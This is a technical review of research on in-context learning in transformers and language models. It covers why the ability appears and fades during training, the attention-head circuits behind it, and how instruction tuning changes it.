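Some indirect evidence suggests that task diversity helps in-context learning. Chen and colleagues also cite Shin and colleagues (2022), who found that merging text from different domains improved in-context learning. But merging corpora changes topics, vocabulary and style all at once, so the improvement may not come from task diversity, and it doesn't show that there is a threshold. Raventós and colleagues could find a threshold because they knew exactly how many tasks were in their data. Chen and colleagues suggest that each type of parallel structure could count as a task, so it might be possible to count tasks in text too. Researchers could then test for a threshold by varying the number of types while keeping the amount of text the same, which Chen and colleagues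 did not do.

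## Does in-context learning fade when training continues for longer?

Developers often train a small model on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the computing power used, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. This practice is called overtraining, and developers who use it assume that a model keeps its abilities as long as the loss continues to fall. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that in-context learning (ICL) can be an exception. In the paper's small transformers, ICL appeared, peaked and then disappeared while the loss kept falling, a pattern the paper called transience. In full language models so far, ICL has instead grown quickly at first, then levelled off, fluctuated or improved slowly.

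### Fading in a small transformer

Singh and colleagues used the handwritten characters from Chan and colleagues' experiments (1,600 characters, with 20 images of each) and the same separate tests of in-context and in-weights learning. Their standard model was a 12-layer transformer that represented each token with 64 numbers. Every training sequence was bursty and every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could predict the label for each training query either by copying it from a matching image in the sequence or by using what was stored in its weights.

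Chan and colleagues stopped training at 500,000 steps, before ICL peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. In these longer runs, accuracy on the ICL test rose, peaked and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased. The change could not be detected from training accuracy or loss, because the model already answered its training sequences perfectly and its loss kept improving.

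The model saw about 1.6 billion sequences in a full run, at 32 per step, out of more than 10²⁷ possible, so it wasn't simply memorising repeated sequences. But each character was the query about a million times, which gave the model ample opportunity to memorise its label.

Chan and colleagues had seen ICL fade when some training sequences contained no matching image, which is easy to explain because copying cannot solve those sequences. In the new runs, ICL faded even though copying could solve every sequence. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never matches the query to the right image perfectly, so copying leaves a small error that a memorised label can remove. They did not test this explanation, but they did find early evidence that copying and memorisation compete for capacity inside the network.

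### What delays the decline

Making the network deeper did not consistently help. ICL reached a lower peak in an 18-layer model than in the 12-layer one, and it declined at a similar rate at every depth. Wider models, which represent each token with more numbers, had higher peaks and slower declines.

More characters also raised the peak and slowed the decline. Going from 10 to 20 images per character raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Singh and colleagues also compared two datasets of 256,000 images each. The one with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each produced a higher peak and a slower decline than the one with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. A larger dataset therefore helps most when it adds new things to learn, perhaps because the model then sees each one less often.

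When the characters followed a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1, roughly as in natural language, ICL peaked much later and then declined slowly. Stopping training at the right time gave a model capable of both ICL and memorisation. With an exponent of 2, a few characters made up most of the training queries, the model memorised them, and ICL never appeared.

The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights by adding the sum of all squared weights to the loss. With a suitable penalty, ICL did not decline during the run. The model's ability to answer from its weights faded instead, and little or none of it remained at the end. When the penalty was too strong, the model never learned to answer from its weights, and ICL still faded.

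Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with token representations from Meta's LLaMA language models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five tokens. ICL was weaker and faded sooner than with images, and with one random initialisation it never appeared. Across eight such datasets, ICL faded wherever it appeared. This shows that ICL can also fade with inputs other than images, but the task was still to match items with labels, and no model in the study was trained on ordinary text.

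A version of the flipped-label test that swapped the labels of two familiar characters may be more relevant to language models. With 1,600 characters, the share of answers that followed the swapped labels rose a little and then fell back without reaching 50%. With 12,800 characters, it passed 50% and then fell, while performance on the standard ICL test had not yet declined. A model can therefore start to lose its ability to override stored associations while it still learns new labels well.

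### Models that reuse their layers

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment over 40 million steps and again found that in-context learning rose early and then gradually declined. They compared an ordinary 12-layer transformer with a grown model and a looped model. A grown model starts with a few layers and periodically duplicates some of them, and the copies then train separately. A looped model applies the same layers several times to each input.

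The grown and looped models kept more of their ICL than the ordinary 12-layer model but were worse at answering from their weights. However, the grown model performed much like the ordinary four-layer model it started from. Its advantage may therefore come from having been shallow early in training rather than from copying layers. That would be hard to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' finding that depth had no consistent effect.

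In another experiment, Kapl and colleagues changed the labels in every training sequence, so the models could not succeed by memorising them. All four models reached nearly 100% accuracy on the ICL test within a million steps. The experiment was too short to rule out a later decline, but a decline would have no obvious cause, since the models had no memorised solution to switch to.

### How far language models have been trained

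Tokens per parameter is a rough measure of overtraining. A common rule of thumb from DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model is that about 20 tokens per parameter make the best use of a fixed training budget. Several open models have used far more. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with all intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) publicly available. The table gives approximate figures for some models whose checkpoints researchers have tested for ICL.

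| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 300 billion | 25 |
| Amber-7B | 1.2 trillion | 170 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 2.6 trillion | 370 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 3.9 trillion | 560 |
| Pythia-410M | 300 billion | 730 |
| Olmo 3 7B | up to 5.9 trillion | up to 840 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 3 trillion | 2,700 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 |

To show that in-context learning fades, researchers would need to test a model on a task it cannot do from memory, and see its scores fall during a single training run and stay lower at later checkpoints. One low score isn't enough, because scores often vary between neighbouring checkpoints. If developers changed the data mixture during the run, that alone could also change the scores.

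### Early growth, then a plateau

The ICLEval benchmark of Chen and colleagues has 2,040 questions that depend as little as possible on knowledge. Some require exact copying, and others require working out a rule from examples, such as how to reorder a list. Chen and colleagues ran it on checkpoints of TinyLlama-1.1B, Baichuan2-7B and Amber-7B. Scores rose quickly until about 200 billion training tokens, then rose slowly or stopped rising.

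For Baichuan2-7B, they also measured knowledge with trivia questions. The model's average ICL score hardly changed after 220 billion tokens, while its trivia score kept rising until training ended at 2.6 trillion tokens. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ICL fell as the model stored more in its weights. The public checkpoints of Baichuan2-7B are 220 billion tokens apart, so they cannot show when the early growth in ICL happened.

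The average also hides differences between tasks. TinyLlama learned to complete a random string from earlier in the text within 10 billion tokens and kept that ability. On a harder copying task, which required finding an entry in a list with many similar keys, its score peaked at about 53% after 419 billion tokens, fluctuated, and was 46% in the finished model. This drop isn't clear evidence of fading, because with 190 questions the standard error of each score is nearly 4 points, and picking the highest of many checkpoints exaggerates the peak. Baichuan2-7B kept improving on tasks such as counting and finding duplicates long after its average had levelled off, while TinyLlama improved only slightly.

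Scores on tasks about text formats were unstable during training. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model's built-in preferences interfere with these tasks and change as training continues. For example, many models answered "JSON" when asked to name a format, although JSON was not one of the labels. On one version of that task, the finished LLaMA2-7B model scored 2% with six demonstrations and 98% with twelve. A low score at one checkpoint can therefore mean that the model needs more demonstrations to overcome a preference, rather than that it has lost the ability to learn from them.

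### Different tasks, different timing

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same data. Most of its tasks use random tokens, so the answers could not have been in the training text. In the simplest task, a sequence of random tokens appears twice, and the model has to supply the token that followed it the first time.

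Pythia-12B could barely do this at step 512 but had developed a meaningful ability by step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. No public checkpoint exists between those steps, so the jump may have been less sudden than it looks. The model developed the ability first for common tokens. The gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed until about step 20,000 and stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 143,000. Niu and colleagues conclude that further training would be unlikely to close the gap.

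Models took much longer to learn to translate single words. After demonstrations such as "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule", the model had to translate "dog", which requires both following the pattern in the prompt and recalling the German word. Performance improved gradually until late in training. Niu and colleagues plotted each model's best checkpoint to show how the ability depends on model size. This is reasonable for comparing sizes, but it cannot show whether performance declined after the best checkpoint.

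In their hardest task, the model had to override a fact. The prompt swaps the capitals of Canada and Germany, making Berlin the capital of Canada, and the model has to answer that Germany's capital is Ottawa. Scores on this task fluctuated heavily throughout training. Sampling error is unlikely to be the only cause, since each score came from 1,000 examples. On two of the random-token tasks, scores on the easier and harder versions also rose and fell at the same checkpoints, which suggests that some checkpoints really are better than others at using context.

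The largest Pythia models in these results were only moderately overtrained, at about 25 tokens per parameter. The smaller ones saw many more tokens per parameter, and Niu and colleagues found broadly similar development in all models with at least 410 million parameters.

### Task recognition and task learning over a training run

Wang and colleagues claim that task recognition and task learning compete, based on tests of 11 models, including Pythia, Amber-7B, Baichuan2-7B and OLMo-7B. They ran the random-label and abstract-label tests on 16 classification datasets at 17 checkpoints of each model and averaged the results.

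They counted competition between two checkpoints when one ability improved, the other got worse, and both changed by more than one percentage point. In symbols,

C = 1 if ΔTR · ΔTL < 0, |ΔTR| > 0.01 and |ΔTL| > 0.01, and C = 0 otherwise,

where ΔTR and ΔTL are the changes in accuracy on the recognition and learning tests. Competition occurred in 37.5% of the intervals for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B and in 56% for MiniCPM-2B, another small open model. These counts are weak evidence that one ability suppresses the other, because two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time.

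Wang and colleagues also measured how much one ability declined for each point the other gained. Models in which this loss was larger tended to end up with lower few-shot accuracy (correlation −0.59). With at most 11 models, the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and differences in data or model size could explain it.

Their results do show that a single score can hide a decline in one ability. Accuracy with correct labels was highest at the end of training, but the two abilities usually peaked at different checkpoints, so one could get worse while the overall score improved. Wang and colleagues tried to recover the lost performance by combining the predictions of two checkpoints of Pythia-1B, the best at recognition and the best at learning. The pair scored 56.3% on average, against 44.6% for the finished Pythia-1B and 51.7% for Pythia-12B.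 But two checkpoints chosen at random scored 52.7%, so most of the improvement over the finished Pythia-1B came from combining two checkpoints rather than from choosing the best ones.

Changing the data late in training affected the few-shot accuracy of MiniCPM-2B. Its accuracy stopped improving in the second half of the first training stage, then rose again when its developers added high-quality labelled data, so the plateau was not a fixed limit.

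### Past a trillion tokens

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2 checkpoints up to about 4 trillion tokens. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models could both copy a repeated label at the first checkpoints tested, after 21 billion and 42 billion tokens respectively. In a harder test, each label appeared only once, so the model had to use the item's class to find the right one. The 7B model could do this by 630 billion tokens and still could at 3.9 trillion, after about six times as much training. Its average margin in favour of the correct label fell slightly, from 0.86 to 0.72, but the test had only 30 prompts. The 1B model never acquired this ability, so its results can't show whether the ability fades with longer training.

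Yang and colleagues used their task with made-up word endings to test OLMo-2-7B during its second training stage. At the end of the first stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts. This rose to 64% within 5 billion more tokens. Accuracy then stayed mostly between 63% and 68%, apart from a dip to 55%. The released model, which averages the weights of three second-stage runs, reached 69%. A model can therefore still get better at using its context after several trillion tokens, but the second stage also used a different data mixture, so these results don't show that longer training caused the improvement.

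The closest result to a decline comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), which covers Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion. In its tests, a model can continue a prompt by following either a memorised pattern or the pattern in the demonstrations. In one test, the demonstrations are obviously true or false claims, and the questions are surprising truths and common misconceptions. As training continued, the models switched back and forth between the two ways of answering instead of moving steadily towards one, although their scores on common datasets were stable.

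The 32B version of Olmo 3 did consistently better on these tests after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. So a large model can get worse at following its context during 400 billion tokens of further training, and standard benchmarks may not show it. But these two checkpoints were selected from a run with many ups and downs, whereas Singh and colleagues' transformers lost in-context learning steadily over a long period.

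None of these studies shows a lasting decline in ICL in a full-scale language model trained to predict the next token. Some BERT-style models, which learn to fill in masked words, do lose one form of ICL during training. Next-token models trained on natural text can also lose other early properties. Aoyama and Wilcox found that Pythia's probabilities predicted human reading times best after about 2 billion tokens and then less well, even as the loss improved. This finding has no direct bearing on few-shot learning.

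### A score that falls while few-shot learning improves

Some measures of ICL do fall steadily in language models as training continues. Kapl and colleagues trained models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters on 100 to 420 billion tokens. At checkpoints along the way, they measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each, as well as the ICL score, defined here as the loss around token 50 minus the loss around token 500. Few-shot performance improved, but the ICL score declined in every model.

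The score fell because predictions early in a text improved more than later ones. In an invented example, the loss falls from 3.5 to 3.0 near token 50 and from 3.0 to 2.6 near token 500. The model predicts better at both positions, but its ICL score drops from 0.5 to 0.4. A longer-trained model knows more and needs less context to make a good prediction, so a falling score is not evidence that it has become worse at learning from a prompt.

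At 3 billion parameters, the grown and looped models ended with higher ICL scores than the ordinary model. With eight demonstrations, the grown model was also about 7 points more accurate than the ordinary one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the looped model's lead had almost disappeared. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each type at each size, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

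### Why natural text might prevent a decline

Singh and colleagues point out that natural language has two of the properties that delayed fading in their experiments: a very large number of distinct items and a skewed frequency distribution. On this view, language models may eventually lose ICL but have not yet been trained for long enough. These properties only postponed the decline in the small transformers, and developers keep training language models for longer.

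A stronger reason to expect ICL to last is that a language model cannot memorise the answer to every training query, whereas a model in the character experiments eventually could. New documents contain names, variables and events that the language model has never seen, and the same name or variable often refers to something different in the next document. Context therefore keeps lowering the loss however much the model has stored. Kapl and colleagues' experiment with changing labels is an extreme case of this. Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments also support this expectation, since above a certain number of tasks, further training moved the model towards the general solution and away from the memorised one.

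The networks and their training also differ. Kapl and colleagues' 3B model represents each token with 2,048 numbers, compared with 64 in Singh and colleagues' standard model, and wider models lost ICL more slowly. Language-model developers commonly use weight decay, which is closely related to L2 regularisation. Weight decay probably affects language models somewhat differently, because the L2 penalty that preserved ICL in the small transformers left them with almost no in-weights learning, whereas language models remember many facts.

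These arguments apply best to prompts with new information. They are weaker when a prompt contradicts something the model has seen thousands of times, because more training can strengthen the stored answer without making the model better at overriding it. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, fading appeared in the test with swapped labels before it appeared in the standard test. The closest equivalent in language models is Niu and colleagues' test with swapped capitals, which produced some of the least stable scores. Running swapped-label tests on many checkpoints of a heavily overtrained model would show whether the fluctuations hide a slow decline.

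## What changes inside the network when in-context learning appears and fades?

In-context learning (ICL) appears in small transformers when attention heads in two layers start to work together. In the best-studied case, it fades when the heads in the earlier layer change what they attend to. Researchers can trace both changes head by head in two-layer networks. In full language models, they mostly disable heads and see which abilities get worse. Those experiments suggest that few-shot learning depends mainly on a different kind of head.

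### A circuit that copies

Suppose a model has read the tokens below and must predict the next one. The tokeniser has split "Dursleys" into two tokens.

The | Durs | leys | left | . | The | Durs | ?

An induction head can supply "leys", but it needs help from a head in an earlier layer.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that token forward. The representation of "leys" now also records that "Durs" came before it.
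2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Durs", with these records. The record at "leys" matches, so the head puts most of its attention there and raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

A head computes each key from the representation at that position. Without the previous-token head, the key at "leys" would contain no information about "Durs", and the induction head could not find a match. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore cannot form this circuit.

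The circuit works for any pair of tokens because it matches tokens in the context instead of recalling memorized pairs. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by testing models on sequences of random tokens repeated in the same order. Copying can also mislead a model. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had formed induction heads.

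The circuit is also mathematically simple. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these accounted for the emergence of an induction head.

### The jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning with an ICL score, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In every model with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (natural-log units) between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

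To test whether induction heads caused the jump in ICL, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key was a learned blend of the current and previous tokens' keys, which serves the same function as a previous-token head. One-layer models then developed ICL, and deeper models developed it earlier.

Olsson and colleagues also disabled individual heads in trained models, a method called ablation. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the ICL score came from induction heads. The result was less clear in small models that also had MLPs, the layers that process each position separately. They did not ablate the largest models, where the evidence is mostly that the heads and the jump in ICL appeared together, in some cases based on only 15 checkpoints. They point out that the jump could mark when a model becomes able to combine layers in general, which would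 produce induction heads and other useful heads at once.

Some induction heads do more than copy exactly. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that helped with translation by attending to the matching word in another language. Another head worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type. These examples make it plausible that matching and copying could support few-shot learning, but there are too few of them to show how much of it this mechanism explains.

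The ICL score turned out to be a weak part of the argument. Şahin and colleagues found that the score got worse over time in their model trained without the loss on copyable tokens, even though that model could still learn from demonstrations. When they computed the score only on tokens that copying could not predict, a normally trained model no longer showed a sudden jump. The jump therefore seems to show when a model learns to copy, not when it gains in-context learning in general.

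### What replaces in-context learning in a two-layer model

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of a small transformer to explain why ICL fades, as it had in the 2023 experiments with handwritten characters. The transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two labelled images and a query, and one of the two images always showed the same character as the query. The dataset had 12,800 characters with 20 images of each, and every character kept its label throughout training.

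They used four tests to find out how the network reached its answers. In the illustration below, characters A, B and C had the labels 24, 25 and 26 in training, and the query is always a new image of A. The last two columns show the answers that two possible strategies would give. ICL copies the label of the matching image in the context. The hybrid strategy uses the weights to decide which label belongs to A, but can only choose from labels in the context.

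| Test | Context | ICL answers | Hybrid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | A→0, B→1 | 0 | a guess |
| In-weights | B→25, C→26 | a guess | a guess |
| Hybrid | B→24, C→26 | a guess | 24 |
| Flip | A→25, B→24 | 25 | 24 |

A network that passes the in-weights test would also pass the hybrid test, so the sign of the hybrid strategy is passing the hybrid test while failing the in-weights test. The flip test shows which strategy dominates when the network has both.

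Accuracy on the ICL test rose early and later fell back to chance. As it fell, accuracy on the hybrid test climbed to nearly 99%. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and over that period the network's answers on the flip test shifted from the labels in the context to the labels from training. The network barely learned to recall labels without seeing them in the context. Even in a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the in-weights test reached only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing. After ICL faded, the network still needed to see the right label in the context, but it ignored which image the label was attached to.

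### Layer 2 stays and layer 1 changes

To locate the change, Singh and colleagues took layer 2 from the end of training, when ICL had disappeared, and joined it to layer 1 from each earlier checkpoint in the same run. Except at the very start of training, each combined network behaved almost exactly like the original network at the checkpoint that supplied layer 1. ICL rose and fell at about the same points as in the original run, even though layer 2 stayed the same throughout.

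They then did the reverse, fixing layer 1 at one checkpoint and taking layer 2 from later ones. The network's behaviour stopped changing after that checkpoint, so the shift from ICL to the hybrid strategy took place in layer 1.

While ICL was strong, some layer 1 heads attended from each label to the image just before it, so each label's representation contained information about its image. Layer 2 heads compared the query with these representations and copied the label that matched best, which is the induction circuit described above. Later in training, the layer 1 heads attended from each label to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that layer 1 then converts a label into a typical representation of its character, using associations stored in the weights, though they could not verify this directly. Layer 2 still copies the label that best matches the query, but on this account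 the information it matches comes from the weights instead of the image in the context.

### Why the two strategies help each other and compete

Because both strategies use layer 2, progress on one can help the other. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with newly randomised labels every time, so that only ICL could work, and it learned very slowly. When they gave it a fixed layer 2 from the end of a normal run, it acquired ICL quickly. ICL is thus easier to acquire when the data also allow the hybrid strategy, so the two strategies do more than compete.

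The layer 2 in that test came from a network that had once used ICL, which might have shaped it. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a network trained only on sequences that the hybrid strategy could solve. Its layer 2 still helped a new network acquire ICL, but only if they took it after the original network had trained on between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. After that, it was probably too specialised.

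The strategies compete over layer 1, since the more a head attends to the label itself, the less it can attend to the previous image. When Singh and colleagues switched a network with a fully formed hybrid strategy to the normal training data, ICL never appeared. Help also seems to go mainly from the hybrid strategy to ICL, since when they prevented layer 1 heads from attending to the previous token, ICL did not develop, but the hybrid strategy formed at about the usual time.

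They summarise this in a small mathematical model with the loss

L = (E_ICL + μ) · E_hybrid + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

Here E_ICL is the error of the ICL circuit, built from the vectors a, b and c, and E_hybrid is the error of the hybrid circuit, built from d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent layer 2, while a and d represent the two possible roles of layer 1. The last term penalises having both roles at once. The constant μ gives ICL a small, permanent disadvantage. If μ is above zero, the loss reaches zero only when the hybrid circuit is perfect and a has vanished. ICL still forms first, because a has only 20 numbers to learn and d has 160, but it fades later. If μ is zero, either circuit can bring the loss to zero, so ICL forms first and stays.

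In the real network, μ corresponds to the difficulty of matching two different drawings of the same character. The hybrid strategy avoids this difficulty because it compares the query with a fixed label. When Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the context identical to the query, ICL appeared and persisted, and the flip test settled at almost 100% in favour of the context. With the same change, ICL also showed no sign of declining in the larger set-up of the 2023 experiments. These results support the earlier suggestion that ICL eventually fades because matching is imperfect.

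The result depends on some details of the network and the data. The two-layer model developed ICL with only one of the three position encodings tested. With MLPs added and five images per character instead of 20, ICL disappeared and then came back.

### Choosing the predictor with the lower error

Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, a different team from the one behind the original character experiments, offer a more general account. Their model has two separate predictors and a gate that chooses between them for each input:

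f(x̃) = α(x̃) · g(x) + (1 − α(x̃)) · h(x̃)

The in-weights predictor g uses only the query x. The in-context predictor h takes the whole input x̃ as input and averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. The gate α is 1 when g has the lower expected error and 0 when h does.

With C classes and N training examples of a particular query, g's error exceeds the best possible by about (C − 1)/2 · log(N)/N, and this excess shrinks as N grows. But h always gives some weight to irrelevant examples in the context, so more training cannot bring its error below a certain level. The gate should therefore use the context for rare items and the weights for common ones, and switch to the weights for a rare item as training includes more examples of it. Bryan Chan and colleagues also proved that standard training methods can learn a nearly optimal choice from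 the losses observed during training, without access to the true errors.

Small transformers mostly behaved as predicted. In a task with five common and five rare classes, ICL faded sooner for the common ones, so for a while the network used memory for those and context for the rare ones. ICL did not fade when noisier inputs made memorising harder. On handwritten characters, however, the transformer lost ICL even though heavy noise kept the in-weights predictor from ever beating the in-context one. The theory also gives no clear prediction when both predictors can be perfect. In that case, ICL persisted on the artificial data but partly faded on the characters.

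In both the gating model and the two-layer experiments, ICL fades when it remains slightly less accurate than the alternative. But the gating model treats the predictors as separate, so it cannot explain why ICL develops faster when the network can also use a strategy based on its weights.

The same team tested a real language model, Google's 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano 1. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where a person lives, half of them with invented names and cities. The fine-tuned model gave the right city for all four real names and two of the invented ones. They then added a statement to the prompt that contradicted the fine-tuning data, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg", and asked where the person lives. The original model answered "Kjheergg" for all eight people, but the fine-tuned model did so for only four. It gave the memorised city for two others, including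 Kingston for Kaitlyn, and the non-words "Kxxh" and "Kjee" for the remaining two.

Memorising a fact can therefore weaken a language model's response to a prompt that contradicts it. But the non-words look more like failed copying than recall, so the fine-tuning may also have done some general damage. When the prompt named a familiar city, Toronto, the fine-tuned model nearly always followed it. The experiment used eight prompts and did not examine the model's attention heads, so it cannot show that Gemini has a gate like the one in the theory.

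### Two circuits for Markov chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced how a two-layer transformer with MLPs changes as the number of training tasks grows. Each task was a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The network saw a sequence from one ten-state chain and had to predict the next state.

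The network could predict the next state in two ways. One is a version of the induction circuit, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. This works for any chain, including new ones. The other is to work out which training chain produced the sequence and recall its probabilities. For this, the network uses a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second layer's attention averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the last MLP combines the average with the current state to make a prediction. The average is a task vector, a compact representation of the task. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the task vector from a sequence of chain B while the network was reading chain A, the network predicted as if it were reading chain B.

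Which circuit the network ended up with depended on the number of training chains:

- With fewer than about 94, it memorised the chains and never formed an induction head.
- With between about 94 and 7,000, it formed an induction head and could predict new chains, but with enough training it switched to memorised ones.
- With more than about 7,000, it should keep the general solution indefinitely.

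The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was reading, it rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network can store and retrieve. Its value is less certain because they extrapolated it from runs with fewer chains, and another method gave about 5,000.

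These two circuits look like mechanisms for task learning and task recognition, but the match is not exact. In a simplified version of the network, the task-vector circuit could also predict new chains if the vector was large enough and the training chains were varied enough.

The Markov-chain network also loses its general solution differently from Singh and colleagues' network, which was trained on characters. After the switch, the Markov-chain network's first layer still attends to the previous state, but its second layer stops matching and starts averaging. In Singh and colleagues' network, the first layer changed and the second stayed the same. A fall in ICL therefore doesn't always involve the same change inside the network, even in models with only two layers.

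### Function-vector heads in language models

Language models also have function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself. In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the task is to name a country's capital. An induction head can't copy the answer from this prompt, because there is no earlier "Egypt" to match and "Cairo" doesn't appear.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on normal prompts for a task. They then gave the model prompts for the same task with shuffled answers, replaced the head's output with that average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A large rise means the head's output carries information about which task to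 do, and the rest of the network uses it.

In seven models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap at all. In the other models, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads still tended to score higher than most heads on the induction test, and induction heads tended to score higher than most on the function-vector test. An experiment that disables induction heads can therefore disable some function-vector heads by accident.

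Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by leaving the top heads of one kind intact when they disabled the other. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. The gap widened with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally. In most of the larger models, the ICL score, by contrast, depended more on induction heads. This explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who measured the score rather than few-shot accuracy and had ablations only for small models.

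Some function-vector heads may start out as induction heads. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of training (about 2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads around step 16,000 (about 34 billion). Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

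The study suggests that induction heads may develop into function-vector heads during training. Alternatively, a function-vector head may combine induction with another mechanism, so that its induction score falls as its attention spreads. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which counts against the first explanation. Heads with a function-vector role but little sign of induction were still important, which counts against the second. The study also had only eight intermediate checkpoints per model, too few to follow a head's change closely.

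Şahin and colleagues' training experiment bears on the stepping-stone idea. Their altered model had fewer and weaker induction heads, but it still developed function-vector heads, which still mattered for few-shot tasks. It also began to solve few-shot tasks in which no demonstration contained the answer at about the same point in training as the normal model. Strong induction heads are therefore not required, though weak ones might be, since the altered model could still copy to some extent.

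### How far the small circuits explain few-shot learning

The induction circuit best explains a language model's predictions when the answer is already in the prompt. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 models predicted artificial token sequences that they could learn only from context. Disabling the induction heads reduced performance to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and severely impaired it in the model with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

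The evidence is mixed for ordinary few-shot tasks. Sabry and Belz found that disabling the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than disabling random heads did. The relative drop was largest in models trained only on natural text, even though models trained with added repetition had more induction activity. The models trained with repetition may have spread copying over more heads, so losing a few mattered less. Some of the disabled heads may also have carried function vectors, the problem Yin and Steinhardt identified in earlier ablations.

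Tasks with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" fall between copying and producing a new answer. The right label is in the prompt, but the model has to match a new input to similar ones rather than to an identical token. The character experiments most closely resemble this kind of task, and the more abstract induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model could plausibly perform it.

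Language models show a similar hybrid strategy in task recognition with random labels, where they take the possible answers from the prompt and the pairing of inputs with answers from their weights. But similar behaviour does not prove that the circuits are similar, and the task vectors in the Markov-chain network are only an analogy for function vectors. Gibson and colleagues note that researchers have not yet found the full circuit behind such task representations in large language models.

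The small circuits are least informative about fading in language models, because these studies did not observe a language model's heads switching from context to stored associations during pretraining. Based on the two-layer results, researchers could follow previous-token heads through the checkpoints of a heavily overtrained model and test whether these heads begin to attend elsewhere as the model becomes worse at following swapped labels. They would also need to track the later heads that do the matching, since those were the heads that changed in the Markov-chain network.

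## What does instruction tuning do to in-context learning?

Instruction-tuned models are usually at least as good as their base models at using demonstrations of a familiar task. They are usually worse at following a prompt that briefly contradicts what they learned in training, and often worse at predicting answers that vary from person to person. Most studies compare a base model with the chat model its developer released, so "instruction tuning" in these studies often includes preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

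### New labels and flipped labels

Wei and colleagues showed in 2023 that instruction tuning can improve one kind of in-context learning and weaken another. They compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, giving each model 16 demonstrations per class. When the labels were words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM was more accurate. Its advantage was largest at 8 billion parameters, where it beat PaLM by 9.6% and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

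The result reversed when the demonstrations had flipped labels. PaLM's accuracy, scored against the true labels, fell as low as 31%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. No Flan-PaLM model scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Each score is an average over six datasets with 100 questions each, so its standard error is only about 2 percentage points.

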